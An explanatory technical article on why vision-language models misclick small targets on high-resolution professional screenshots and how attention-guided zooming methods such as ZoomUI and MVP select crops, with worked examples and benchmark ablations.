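# Attention-guided zooming on high-resolution screens, and what it shows about why models click the wrong place

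## Why do models miss small targets on professional screens?

GUI grounding is the task of finding where to click on a screenshot to carry out a written instruction such as "export the layer". (A GUI, or graphical user interface, is the set of windows, menus and icons through which people operate software.) Programs that operate a computer for someone depend on grounding, because even a sensible plan fails if the click lands on the wrong button. Most current systems give the task to a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text as input and outputs text. *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines grounding as predicting the target's coordinates from the instruction and the current screen.

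These models do well on phone screens and web pages. They do much worse on professional software, where a drafting or video-editing program packs many small controls into one very large image. One family of remedies leaves the model unchanged but runs it twice. After the first pass, the method reads the model's attention, a set of internal weights over the parts of the image. It then crops the region with the highest weights, enlarges it and runs the model again. This corrects many misses, though it is not obvious why. The model may have picked the wrong part of the screen from the start, or it may have found the right part but failed to click accurately. Telling these apart requires knowing how the model turns a screenshot into a click.

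### From screenshot to coordinates

Screenshots often lose detail before they reach the model. Many models accept images only up to a certain size, and the software around them shrinks anything larger. *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the main benchmark for this problem, gives a limit of 448×448 pixels for the early model QwenVL and 1344×1344 for UGround, a model built for GUI grounding. Experimenters also set their own limits. *Bel* (2026) tested models on the same benchmark with the longest side of each screenshot at 1,568 pixels or less. *AdaZoom-GUI* (Pei, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the trouble with small elements to the detail lost in shrinking.

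The model then divides the image into a grid of equal squares. Its vision encoder turns each square into a visual token, a long list of numbers that represents the square inside the language model. The encoder also mixes information between squares, so each token includes some information about its surroundings. In Qwen2-VL, an open model that many grounding systems build on, each square is 28×28 pixels, according to *GUI-Actor* (2025), a paper on another way to produce clicks. The words of the instruction also become tokens, and the language model processes all the tokens as one sequence.

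It does so in a stack of layers, and each layer contains several attention heads that work side by side. A head lets one token draw information from the tokens before it. From the drawing token it computes a vector $q$, from each available token $i$ a vector $k_i$, and it gives token $i$ the weight

$$a_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The weights are positive and add up to one. If one keeps only the weights on visual tokens and lays them out on the image grid, the result is an attention map: a picture of how strongly one text token, in one layer and one head, draws on each part of the screenshot. The text token whose map a zooming method reads is the query token. A model with 28 layers of 28 heads has 784 such maps for every text token, and they need not agree.

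Finally, the model writes its answer as text, one token at a time. Some models write fractions, such as "x=0.125, y=0.23". Others write whole numbers on a grid from 0 to 1000, the format *GroundCascade* (Phoulady and Phoulady, 2026) uses in its tests. Ordinary code then converts the numbers into pixel coordinates. This procedure does not tie the digits to the visual token with the largest weight. The model has to learn from examples how to turn a place in an image into numbers, and those numbers have to be more precise than the visual tokens, which are each 28 pixels wide.

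*GUI-Actor* tests how much this last step reduces accuracy by comparing versions of Qwen2-VL-7B trained on the same collection of about a million screenshots. The version that wrote a click point as text scored 15.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro. A version with an added attention component, which picks visual tokens directly instead of writing coordinates, scored 40.7%. On an easier benchmark with lower-resolution images, they scored 87.0% and 89.5%. Writing coordinates therefore seems to reduce accuracy most when targets are small. The comparison doesn't fully isolate this effect, because the second version also learned from every token that overlaps the target rather than from a single point. Other models that write coordinates have since done far better than either version, so writing coordinates can limit accuracy but doesn't have to.

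### A 24-pixel icon on a 4K screen

A toolbar icon on a 3840×2160 screen might be 24 pixels wide and high. If each token covers 28×28 pixels, the screenshot becomes about 137×77 tokens, or roughly 10,500. The icon covers 576 pixels, so it is smaller than a single token, which covers 784.

The icon also rarely fits inside a single token. If its position relative to the grid is random, it falls within one token about 3% of the time, touches two about 29% of the time, and is spread over the corners of four in the remaining two thirds of cases. Each of those four tokens also has to represent whatever lies next to the icon. *GUI-Actor* warns about icons that fall between neighbouring squares, and adds that tokens may represent elements under about 10×10 pixels poorly.

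Shrinking the image makes matters worse quickly. The table follows the same icon through two reductions, the second being the limit in *Bel*.

| | Full size | Half size | Longest side 1,568 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image in pixels | 3840×2160 | 1920×1080 | 1568×882 |
| Visual tokens (approx.) | 137×77 | 69×39 | 56×32 |
| Side of the icon in pixels | 24 | 12 | 9.8 |
| Icon area as a share of one token | 73% | 18% | 12% |
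| Original pixels along one side of a token | 28 | 56 | 69 |

At half size, the icon keeps a quarter of its pixels, and thin lines inside it blur or vanish. Each token now covers 56×56 pixels of the original screen, which is enough space for four such icons, so one vector may have to represent "duplicate", "export", "lock" and "delete" together. At QwenVL's 448 pixels, the icon would be less than three pixels wide, and attention could not recover its shape.

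Full resolution also has a drawback. By the formula above, adding visual tokens reduces the right token's share of the attention weight if the scores stay the same. Suppose the right token has a score $q \cdot k/\sqrt{d}$ of 8 and every other visual token has a score of 0. The right token gets 53% of the weight among the 2,691 tokens of the half-size image, but 22% among the 10,549 tokens of the full-size image. Real attention maps don't have such a flat background, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the effect.

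Rounding coordinates to a grid from 0 to 1000 would not make the model miss the icon. One step on the grid equals 3.84 pixels across and 2.16 pixels down on this screen, so the icon still contains about six columns and eleven rows of grid points. But a small error in locating the icon would cause a miss, because its edge is only 12 pixels from its centre, or 0.3% of the screen's width.

Li and colleagues found the pattern this arithmetic predicts. They sorted the items of an existing benchmark by how much of the image the target fills, and the accuracy of all four models they plotted, both specialised and general, fell as targets shrank. This is a correlation, and small elements differ from large ones in more than size. For example, many are unlabelled icons.

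### The benchmarks and the scores

ScreenSpot-Pro, the benchmark that Li and colleagues then built, contains 1,581 instructions, each with its own screenshot. They come from 23 applications, including Photoshop, AutoCAD, MATLAB and Excel, and from everyday tasks in Windows, macOS and Linux. People with at least five years' experience with the software recorded them during their normal work, using a shortcut key that froze the screen so they could draw a box around the target and write the instruction immediately. At least two annotators then checked that each instruction matched exactly one target and that the box covered only the clickable area.

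The team preferred screens larger than 1920×1080 pixels, captured both displays when an annotator used two, and turned monitor scaling off. Turning scaling off makes targets smaller than they would be on many real setups, and so harder to hit, because people with dense monitors commonly let the operating system enlarge the interface.

The average target fills 0.07% of the screenshot, compared with 2.01% in ScreenSpot, the earlier benchmark that the new one was meant to make harder. On a 4K screen, 0.07% is roughly a square 76 pixels wide, or nearly three tokens across, so the 24-pixel icon above is at the hard end of the range. According to the paper's list of software, 977 targets carry text and 604 are icons. An element counts as an icon only if no text accompanies it.

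A prediction is correct if the point falls inside the target's box. For models that output a box, its centre is used as the point. A click one pixel outside the target's box counts the same as a click on the opposite side of the screen. The *ScreenSpot-Pro Leaderboard* (2025) reports the share of all items each model gets right when it always outputs its most probable next token.

Three other benchmarks recur in this literature:

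- ScreenSpot-v2 is a corrected edition of ScreenSpot, with 1,272 instructions for phones, desktops and web pages. Its screenshots typically have much lower resolution than those of ScreenSpot-Pro, as Pei and colleagues note.
- UI-Vision covers desktop software, with 5,479 instructions on 1,181 screenshots. It separates basic instructions from functional ones, which describe what the element does, and spatial ones, which describe where it is.
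- OSWorld-G has 564 instructions for desktop screens and tests, among other things, text matching, layout and fine manipulation. In 54 of them the target is absent from the screen, so Phoulady and Phoulady score only the other 510.

Before any zooming, the 4-billion-parameter model that Pei and colleagues trained scores 94.3% on ScreenSpot-v2 but only 61.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro.

When ScreenSpot-Pro appeared in January 2025, the best model that worked from the whole screenshot was OS-Atlas-7B, with 18.9%. It hit 28.1% of the text targets and 4.0% of the icons. GPT-4o, then a leading general model, managed 0.8%. (Li and colleagues also tried methods that crop the screenshot, with much better results.)

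The highest score with a documented single pass is now 73.69%, which Phoulady and Phoulady measured in November 2026 with Indeed-UI-32B, a model made for high-resolution grounding. The same model reaches 82.67% if it can also look at a crop. Higher single-pass scores may well exist. They also cite 92.7% for OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6 Astra, but don't state how many passes it made or whether it used a zoom tool, so this may not be a single-pass score. Small models have also improved, and *One Forward Beats Two* (2026) reports 66.2% for a 4-billion-parameter model in one pass.

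Comparisons across papers are approximate because reported scores for the same model can differ. *AdaGround* (2026) reports 51.3% for Qwen3-VL-8B in a single pass and lists 55.0% from another group's run. For the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B, *GUI-Actor* lists 25.9% and *Bel* measures 13.8%. *Bel*'s cap on image size may explain some of that gap, but prompts can also affect scores, and neither paper isolates the cause.

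Indeed-UI scored 73.69% when Phoulady and Phoulady allowed it about 100 million pixels per image, roughly twelve 4K screens. Shrinking the input to fit a small limit therefore cannot explain the 416 clicks that still missed. The tokens are still coarse and the model still has to write coordinates as numerals, but there may also be another cause.

There are good reasons to suspect that part of it is language. Li and colleagues translated their instructions into Chinese and left the screenshots alone, and UGround fell from 16.5% to 7.7%. Pei and colleagues went the other way. They had a much larger model rewrite each instruction as an explicit description of the element and its position, and their small model rose from 61.6% to 69.7% without any zoom. (The larger model saw the screenshot too, so it may have supplied some of the locating along with the wording.)

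Results on UI-Vision also suggest that a target can be hard to identify as well as hard to see. In *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026), Qwen3-VL's accuracy from a single view is 54.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro but 27.3% on UI-Vision. Phoulady and Phoulady tested a stronger model, Qwen3.6-27B, on UI-Vision. In one pass, it got 71.2% of the basic instructions right, 66.5% of the functional ones and 60.4% of the spatial ones.

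### Three ways to miss

The score treats all misses alike, so we need more terms to distinguish them. In the earlier example of the 4K screen, the instruction is "export the layer". The correct target is a 24-pixel icon in a row at the bottom of the layers panel, next to the icon for "duplicate layer". The model outputs coordinates that land on "duplicate layer". We then use the query token's attention map to select the region with the most attention, say a rectangle of 960×540 pixels.

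Suppose the rectangle is at the top left of the screen, around the File menu, which has its own export command, and the icon is outside the rectangle. A wrong click in this case is an attention failure, meaning that the region the attention selects does not include the target. Zooming in on that rectangle gives the model a sharper view of an area that does not contain the icon.

Suppose instead that the rectangle covers the layers panel and includes the export icon, but the model still clicks the wrong place. This is a readout failure, because the selected region includes the target but the model did not turn that region into a correct click. A second look could help here. Enlarged four times, the rectangle fills the screen and the icon is 96 pixels wide, more than three tokens across.

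If the model now clicks "export", the closer view has fixed the error. If it clicks "duplicate" again, the miss is a recognition failure, which is a readout failure that persists on an enlarged crop containing the target because the model picks the wrong element. If the second click lands in the gap beside the export icon, the miss is still a readout failure, but the error is in the click's position rather than the choice of icon.

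Whether a miss counts as an attention failure or a readout failure depends on how the region is selected. The same missed click may be an attention failure with a crop of 500 pixels and a readout failure with a crop of 1,000 pixels. A region as large as the screen would make every miss a readout failure, because it includes every target, while a region the size of one token would make nearly all misses attention failures. The containment rate, the share of cases in which the selected region or regions include the target, therefore means little without the size of the region and the layer, head and query token used to select it.

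## How is a crop chosen from a model's attention?

The idea of using a model's attention to decide where to zoom comes partly from work on photographs. A model that misreads a small street sign in a photograph may have failed to find the sign, or may have found it but failed to make out the letters. Errors with small icons on a screen can have the same two causes.

### Attention on photographs

Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, tried to separate these two explanations. They sorted the questions in TextVQA, a dataset about text in photographs, by how much of the image the relevant text fills. LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, answered 50.7% correctly when the text filled at least 5% of the image and 39.4% when it filled less than 0.5%. The team then cut out a square around the correct text, enlarged it and gave it to the model along with the original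 photograph. Accuracy on the smallest text rose to 70.0%. The crop also shows the model where the answer is, so the extra detail may not account for the whole rise.

To check whether the model had already located the text by itself, the team read the attention of the token at which the answer begins, averaged over heads. Raw weights can mislead here. Models may use a few visual tokens, known as registers, to hold information about the image as a whole, and those tokens can receive high weights whatever the question is. The team therefore divided each weight by the weight that the same visual token receives when the instruction is "Write a general description of the image":

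$$A_{\text{rel}}(i) = \frac{a_i(\text{question})}{a_i(\text{general description})}$$

Suppose a patch of blank sky has a weight of 0.10 for both a question about the street sign and the general description. Its relative attention is 1. A token on the sign might have weights of 0.02 and 0.004, which gives it a relative attention of 5, even though its raw weight for the question is a fifth of the sky's. A drawback of dividing is that it can also inflate a token whose weight is tiny in both cases.

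For each photograph, the team added up the relative attention inside the box around the correct text and divided it by the average for all boxes of that size in the image. The ratio was above 1 in most layers of all four models they examined, and it was about as high for wrong answers as for right ones. They concluded that the models tend to attend to the right place even when they answer incorrectly.

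That is weaker evidence than a high containment rate. If the text fills 0.5% of the photograph, a ratio of 3 gives its box only about 1.5% of the relative attention, and some other part of the image could easily have more. The ratio shows that the text gets more attention on average than its area alone would predict, but not how often the best crop would include it.

The team's cropping method, ViCrop, slides square windows of several sizes over the map of relative attention and finds the position with the largest sum for each size. A bigger window nearly always contains more attention, so the sum alone isn't enough to choose the size. ViCrop picks the size whose largest sum stands out most from the sums at adjacent positions. It then enlarges that crop and gives it to the model alongside the original image.

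With this method, LLaVA-1.5 rose from 47.8% to 55.2% on TextVQA. On V\*, a benchmark of high-resolution photographs with small details, it rose from 42.4% to 47.6%, and to 62.3% when the team cut each photograph into blocks of less than 1024×1024 pixels, computed the attention separately for each block and joined the maps together. Without this step, as with shrunken screenshots, attention can't be used to locate details that were lost when the image was shrunk.

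ViCrop helped least with questions about counting and relations between objects, which the team attributes to the method's use of a single crop. A single crop seems better suited to clicking on a screen, since there is usually one target. But a dense screen has hundreds of controls that look alike, and the model has to return a position instead of a word.

### Using the attention map as the click

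In *Attention-driven GUI Grounding*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024) had already tried the most direct approach to screens, skipping the written coordinates and clicking where the model's attention is highest. Their method, TAG, needs no extra training and doesn't zoom. They applied it to MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a general-purpose model with 8.5 billion parameters.

TAG's prompt makes the model describe the relevant element before locating it. An instruction such as "take a photo as input" doesn't name anything on the screen, but a description would mention the camera button. TAG uses the tokens of this description as query tokens. For each one, it ranks the language model's 1,024 attention heads by the total weight they place on the image, then adds up the maps of the top ten.

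MiniCPM needs one more step, because it compresses the squares of the image into a smaller set of visual tokens before the language model receives them. TAG multiplies the weights on these compressed tokens by a second set of weights, which record how much each compressed token drew on each square:

$$R = \bar{A}_{\text{text}\to\text{compressed}} \times A_{\text{compressed}\to\text{squares}}$$

It averages the result over the description tokens, keeps the squares above a threshold, and groups those that touch. The click point is the centre of the group with the highest average.

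On ScreenSpot, an older and easier benchmark, MiniCPM scored 36.0% when it wrote coordinates and 54.8% with TAG. Much of the gain came from text. On phone screens, accuracy rose from 40.3% to 88.3% on text and from 14.0% to 29.3% on icons. Most of the improvement on phone text came from using attention at all, since a basic version without the description or the selection of heads reached 71.8%. So this model's attention contained information about position that was missing from its written coordinates.

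On professional screens the approach breaks down. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Trifuse*, list TAG at 3.0% on ScreenSpot-Pro. They also tested attention alone with a different model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and their own way of selecting tokens and heads. It scored 8.0%, about half the 16.1% they list for the same model when it writes coordinates. (Models trained to answer through their attention, such as *GUI-Actor* and *GUI-AIMA* (2025), do far better.)

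Choosing a crop requires a less precise attention map than picking out the right token, because the crop is a rectangle hundreds of pixels wide that only has to include the target.

### ZoomUI: the window with the largest sum

*Zoom to Essence* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes ZoomUI, which chooses crops using the attention of general Qwen models. It first rewrites the instruction as a description of how the target looks. The model then writes its answer as a box, [x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂].

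ZoomUI reads attention at four query tokens: the opening bracket and the three commas. Each of them comes right before a number. Since a language model uses its state at one token to predict the next, these are the points where it has to work out a position. ZoomUI takes the maps from one layer, about 70% of the way through the stack, and keeps the highest weight that any head at any of the four tokens gives to each visual token $i$:

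$$M_i = \max_{t,\,h}\; a_i^{(t,h)}$$

Here $t$ runs over the four query tokens and $h$ over the heads. With 28 heads, $M$ combines 112 maps. Its values no longer add up to one, which doesn't matter for what follows.

ZoomUI then slides a window of 784×784 pixels over the map. If each visual token covers 28×28 pixels, the window is 28 tokens wide and 28 high. The score of a window whose top-left token is in row $u$ and column $v$ is the sum of everything inside it:

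$$S(u,v) = \sum_{r=0}^{27}\sum_{c=0}^{27} M(u+r,\; v+c)$$

On the 4K screen from the previous section, which has 137×77 tokens, the window has 5,500 possible positions (110×50). ZoomUI picks the position with the largest score, crops that region and enlarges it twofold. It then repeats the procedure on the enlarged crop, for up to three rounds.

Each round halves the side length of the region. If the first crop is 784 pixels wide on the original screen, the second is 392 and the third 196, so a 24-pixel icon takes up about an eighth of the third crop's width. But a mistake in an early round is final, because later rounds search only within the previous crop. If each round kept the target 90% of the time, independently of the others, three rounds would keep it 73% of the time.

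### MVP: several crops and a vote

In *MVP*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) avoid this chain by choosing all their crops at once. They noticed that a model's click can move a long way when the screenshot shifts by a few pixels, so they collect clicks from several views and look for agreement. Their method, Multi-View Prediction, works with models that write a single point, such as "(123,456)". The steps below use the settings for one of these models, GTA1-7B, which was trained for GUI grounding.

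1. The model runs on the full screenshot and writes a click. MVP reads the attention at the comma between the two numbers, in layer 20, and averages it over all $H$ heads:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} a_i^{(h)}$$

2. MVP takes the 100 visual tokens with the highest averages. Around the centre of each one it draws a candidate crop of 1280×720 pixels.

3. It ranks each candidate $R$ by how many of the 100 tokens have their centres $(x_i, y_i)$ inside it. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the centre is inside and 0 if not:

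$$\text{rank}(R) = \sum_{i=1}^{100} \mathbf{1}\big[(x_i, y_i) \in R\big]$$

4. It keeps the four highest-ranked crops, enlarges each to 2560×1440 pixels and runs the model on every one. Together with the click from the full screenshot, this gives five clicks.

5. It groups clicks that lie within 14 pixels of a shared centre. The average position of the largest group is the final answer. If several groups are equally large, MVP prefers the one whose crops contain more of the 100 tokens.

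For the two Qwen3-VL models they tested, Zhang, Pan and colleagues use two crops instead of four. They call their grouping method K-means, but it doesn't fix the number of groups in advance, as K-means usually does. It starts from one click, adds any others within 14 pixels of the group's current centre, and starts a new group when no more fit. The 14-pixel limit suits small targets, but on a wide menu entry, correct clicks at opposite ends would fall into different groups and might lose to two wrong clicks that happen to land in the same place.

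The ranking does not require the crops to be far apart. Two candidates centred on neighbouring tokens contain almost the same high-attention tokens, so they rank almost equally, and the four chosen crops may all show nearly the same part of the screen. The vote then mostly tests whether the model's click is stable under small shifts of the crop, and provides little protection if the attention is on the wrong area.

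### From weights to a click: a worked example

A small example shows how these rules differ. Dividing a 1600×1000-pixel screen into squares of 200×200 pixels, much larger than real ones, gives a grid of eight columns and five rows. The instruction is again "export the layer", and the export icon is in the layers panel at the bottom right. The numbers are attention weights in percent.

| | Col. 1 | Col. 2 | Col. 3 | Col. 4 | Col. 5 | Col. 6 | Col. 7 | Col. 8 |
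|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | **18** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Row 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Row 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **9** | **12** | 2 |
| Row 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **11** | **10** | 2 |

The highest single weight, 18%, is near the top left. It might belong to a register, or to the File menu. A method that centres its crop on the highest value would zoom in there and leave out the icon. Ma and colleagues centre their crop this way, but their map combines attention with recognised text and descriptions of icons, which should make a stray peak less likely.

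The next step is to slide a window of two by two tokens over the grid, as ZoomUI does on a larger scale, and add up the attention inside it. Any window containing the stray token adds up to 18 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 21. The window over rows 4 and 5 and columns 6 and 7 has the highest total, 9 + 12 + 11 + 10 = 42, because the attention around the icon covers several adjoining tokens, while the stray token's neighbours have little.

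This protection fails if the stray token has a weight above 39 on the same scale, because its window would then score higher than the panel's. Even a weight that high would not affect MVP's counting rule. Suppose the rule takes the five highest tokens, shown in bold, and draws a crop of three by three tokens around each, shifted where necessary to stay on the screen. The crop around the stray token contains only one of the five, however high its weight, while the crop around any of the other four contains all four of them.

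But counting also discards how high each token's attention is, so a long toolbar with many moderately high tokens can outrank a small target with a few very high ones. With a real model, a 24-pixel icon touches at most four visual tokens, so most of MVP's 100 tokens must lie elsewhere. The rule works when they lie around the target, for instance on the rest of its panel, and fails when they cluster around similar controls in another part of the window.

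The winning two-by-two window covers the pixels from 1000 to 1400 horizontally and from 600 to 1000 vertically. Enlarged twofold, it becomes an image of 800×800 pixels. Suppose the model clicks at (430, 610) in this image. To get back to the full screen, the software divides by the enlargement $s$ and adds the position of the crop's top-left corner $(x_0, y_0)$:

$$x = x_0 + \frac{x'}{s} = 1000 + \frac{430}{2} = 1215, \qquad y = y_0 + \frac{y'}{s} = 600 + \frac{610}{2} = 905$$

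The click lands at (1215, 905). If the model gives positions on a scale from 0 to 1000 instead of in pixels, the software multiplies each coordinate by the crop's width or height, here 400 pixels, divides by 1000, and then adds the corner's coordinate. An error of 20 pixels in the enlarged image becomes 10 pixels on the screen, which is still within a 24-pixel icon if the model was aiming at its centre.

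After several rounds of zooming, the software undoes them in reverse order. Say a second crop starts at (200, 400) within the 800×800 image, again enlarged twofold, and the model clicks at (460, 420). That point is (200 + 230, 400 + 210) = (430, 610) in the first crop, and (1215, 905) on the screen. *GUI-Lens* (2026), which also crops in successive steps, likewise converts only the final click back to the original screen. If the software shifts a crop near an edge to keep it on the screen, it has to add the coordinates of the shifted crop's corner, or every click will be off by the size of the shift.

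MVP has to convert the clicks to screen coordinates before the vote. Suppose the five clicks are then at (1215, 905), (1218, 903), (1213, 908), (1250, 905) and (640, 210). The first three form a group with an average of about (1215, 905). The fourth is 35 pixels away and forms its own group, as does the fifth.

### Which layers and heads

ZoomUI and MVP read attention at almost the same depth. MVP uses layer 20 of GTA1-7B's 28 layers, which is 71% of the way through the model, compared with 70% for ZoomUI. Liu and colleagues found that both earlier layers and the last layers gave worse results. Their explanation is that the model hasn't yet identified the target in the early layers and is mainly choosing the next piece of text in the last ones. The choice of layer mattered less on photographs. When Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues averaged the relative attention over all layers, LLaVA-1.5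 scored 55.5% on TextVQA, compared with 55.2% when they selected a single layer.

ZoomUI takes the maximum across attention heads, while MVP takes the average. If one head out of 28 puts 30% of its weight on a token and the others put none there, the maximum is 30% and the average is about 1%, so the token stands out in ZoomUI's map but nearly vanishes from MVP's. Keeping that peak is useful if the token is on the target and harmful if it is a register. ZoomUI relies on its windowed sum to outweigh isolated peaks. MVP's average removes many of them, but it also removes the contribution of any head that is alone in attending to the target.

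Ma and colleagues tested a third option, which is to keep only a few heads. For each head, they group the attention into connected regions and compute the entropy of the shares $R_j$ that the regions receive:

$$H = -\sum_j R_j \log R_j$$

Entropy is 0 for a head with all its attention in one region and about 1.39 for a head that splits it evenly over four. The method keeps the six heads with the lowest entropy. On ScreenSpot, attention from these six heads located 58.5% of the targets, compared with 14.9% for the upper half of the layers and 10.2% for all heads together.

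Most heads seem to add little but noise when the click is taken directly from the attention map. Low entropy is only a proxy for a head's usefulness, because a head that always attends to the same useless token would also have an entropy of 0. TAG's criterion, the total attention weight on the image, is also indirect, because it selects heads that attend strongly to the image without checking which part they attend to.

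MVP shows that averaging attention over all heads can be good enough for choosing a crop. Its crops are large, and even a blurred map can have most of its highest-attention tokens in the right part of the screen. GTA1's training may also help. None of these papers compares the average, the maximum and the selected heads on the same model with the same crops, so the size of the difference is unknown.

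### Which token to read

Zhang, Pan and colleagues compared query tokens by running GTA1-7B on ScreenSpot-Pro. They used layer 20, 100 tokens and four crops in every run, and changed only the token whose attention was used to choose the crops.

| Query token | Selected crops that include the target | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens of the instruction, averaged | 79.5% | 60.5% |
| First generated token | 73.1% | 52.2% |
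| Comma between x and y | 83.4% | 61.7% |
| Final generated token | 50.9% | 33.3% |

The paper describes the middle column as the share of the four selected views that contain the target. This could mean the share of individual crops that contain it, or the share of cases in which at least one of the four crops does. If it means the share of individual crops, the containment rate, which needs only one successful crop per case, is at least as high as the table's figures and probably higher.

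Even the weakest token does much better than chance. A 1280×720 crop covers one ninth of a 4K screen, so a randomly placed crop would include a small target about 11% of the time, or about 25% of the time on a 2560×1440 screen.

Zooming into poor crops can lower accuracy. GTA1-7B scores 49.8% without zooming but 33.3% with crops chosen by the final token, because up to four of the five votes then come from images that may not show the target, and these can outvote a correct click on the full screen. When the first generated token is used to choose the crops, 73.1% of them contain the target, but the final accuracy is only 2.4 points higher than without zooming.

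The order of the four tokens fits what the model has to do at each point. The first generated token is a marker that opens the answer, and what follows it may be formatting rather than a position. At the comma, the model is about to write y and needs the target's location. The final token is a marker that ends the answer, and by then both numbers are complete, so the model no longer needs the location.

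In "export the layer", the model processes "export" before "layer", so at that point it can't yet tell which of several export commands is meant. Averaging attention over all the words of the instruction includes these early ones, yet final accuracy is only 1.2 points lower than with the comma's attention. Liu and colleagues got much worse results with attention from before the answer, which in Qwen2.5-VL tended towards the top-left corner of the screen. They used a general model and took the maximum over heads, whereas GTA1 was trained on grounding and MVP averages over heads. Either difference could have affected the results.

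The comma has a small advantage, but its attention is not independent of the answer. The model has already written x when it reaches the comma, so the comma can draw on those digits. If x is right, a crop one third as wide as the screen, placed around the correct column, only needs to be at the right height. If x is wrong, it may lead the attention to the wrong column, and the error in the click will then misplace the crop too.

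The model has already written x when it reaches the comma, which matters little for improving clicks but a great deal for working out why one missed. Suppose the model writes an x near the File menu, and the attention at the comma then selects the File menu. By the definitions above, this is an attention failure. But the model might have attended to the layers panel until it wrote the first digit, in which case the mistake began with the number, and the attention followed it. Agreement between the click and the attention at the comma is also only weak evidence that the click is right, because the attention could already draw on x, which is half of the click.

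This problem doesn't affect the instruction tokens, because they come before any digit. Their 79.5% suggests that GTA1 has usually located the right part of the screen before it begins to write, and that reading x adds at most a few points. This inference rests on a single model, and the two rows differ in more than timing, because one averages over many tokens and the other reads only one. ZoomUI's map can't settle the question, because taking the maximum mixes attention from the opening bracket, which comes before all the numbers, with attention from the three commas that follow the first, second and third numbers.

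## How much of the gain comes from the closer look?

MVP, which takes a vote over clicks from several enlarged crops, raises accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro by 10 to 19 percentage points, depending on the model. Some of this gain may come from the enlargement, since a small icon covers more visual tokens in an enlarged crop and the model can see it better. But MVP also collects up to five clicks instead of one, and several attempts could beat a single attempt even if none of the crops showed the icon better. Zhang and colleagues, who designed MVP, tested enough variants on GTA1-7B to estimate roughly how much each part contributes.

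### Gains on large and ordinary screens

The table gives accuracy in percent without and with MVP. UI-TARS-1.5-7B is the ByteDance model that GTA1 builds on, and the two Qwen models are general-purpose.

| | ScreenSpot-Pro | UI-Vision | OSWorld-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41.9 → 56.1 | 22.2 → 25.6 | 61.9 → 66.8 |
| GTA1-7B | 49.8 → 61.7 | 26.5 → 30.5 | 67.5 → 68.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.0 → 65.3 | 27.2 → 31.9 | 68.8 → 72.7 |
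| Qwen3-VL-32B | 55.3 → 74.0 | 36.4 → 44.1 | 71.7 → 72.0 |

Within ScreenSpot-Pro, the gains vary by type of software. GTA1 gained 20.9 points on operating-system tasks and 15.8 on computer-aided design, but only 4.3 on office programs, where it already scored 74.8%.

No model gained more than five points on OSWorld-G. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to resolution. The benchmark's screenshots are 720p or 1080p, and they think models click more consistently on such screens, which leaves fewer errors for voting to correct. That may be right, but small gains would also be expected if the closer look were what helped, because cropping changes less on small screens. An MVP crop covers a ninth of a 4K screen, but 44% of a 1080p screen and all of a 720p screen, so it removes much less of the surroundings on OSWorld-G.

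With full screenshots on ScreenSpot-Pro, Qwen3-VL-32B does hardly better than the 8-billion-parameter version, but with MVP it is 8.7 points ahead. On OSWorld-G it starts 2.9 points ahead and gains almost nothing with MVP. Very large screenshots seem to hold this model back in particular. The variants below all use GTA1, and the breakdown for Qwen3-VL-32B could look quite different.

### Taking GTA1's gain apart

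| GTA1-7B on ScreenSpot-Pro | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One click on the full screenshot | 49.8% |
| Four full-screen copies with a border, vote | 57.3% |
| Four attention crops at original size, vote | 59.1% |
| Four attention crops enlarged twofold, vote (MVP) | 61.7% |
| Enlarged crops, one click picked at random | 55.7% |
| Enlarged crops, average of all clicks | 46.6% |

The bordered copies test voting without a closer look. Each copy shows the whole screenshot with a border 28 pixels wide, so the icon is no larger or sharper than in the original. Accuracy still rises by 7.5 points, nearly two thirds of MVP's gain. Voting over bordered copies is also a fairer baseline for MVP than a single click, because both methods run the model several times.

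Picking one click at random instead keeps the enlarged crops but removes the vote, and accuracy is 5.9 points above the baseline. The gain from a single enlarged crop may be slightly higher. If the random draw includes the click on the full screenshot, as MVP's vote does, the four crops must average about 57.2% to give 55.7% overall. Some of these crops also leave out the target, which guarantees a miss, so the measured gain is the benefit of enlargement minus the losses from those misses.

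Averaging the clicks uses the information from every crop but combines it badly. If four clicks land on the icon and the fifth lands 1,000 pixels away, the average is 200 pixels off. A vote would discard the stray click. Averaging still reaches 46.6%, which suggests that the clicks often agree closely, because one stray click is usually enough to pull the average off a small target.

The closer look accounts for somewhere between 37% and 62% of the total gain of 11.9 points, depending partly on whether enlarged crops or voting is added first. Adding the crops to a method that already votes raises GTA1 from 57.3% to 61.7%, a gain of 4.4 points. Adding them to a method that doesn't vote adds 5.9 points, or about 7.4 if the random draw includes the full screenshot.

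Voting alone adds 7.5 points and the closer look alone adds at least 5.9, but together they add 11.9, not 13.4 or more. Both methods fix some of the same misses, so adding their separate gains counts those misses twice.

Another problem with comparing the first four rows of the table in order is that one step changes several things at once. Going from bordered copies to crops at original size removes most of the distracting controls and, on a 4K screen, cuts the image from roughly 10,500 visual tokens to about 1,200. It also makes the views differ more from one another and leaves the target out of some of them. If the software shrinks the full screenshot before the model receives it, even a crop at original size restores some detail. The 1.8-point gain is the net effect of all these changes. Only the step from 59.1% to 61.7% changes a single thing, the size of the crops. Enlarging them adds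 no information, but it spreads the icon over more tokens.

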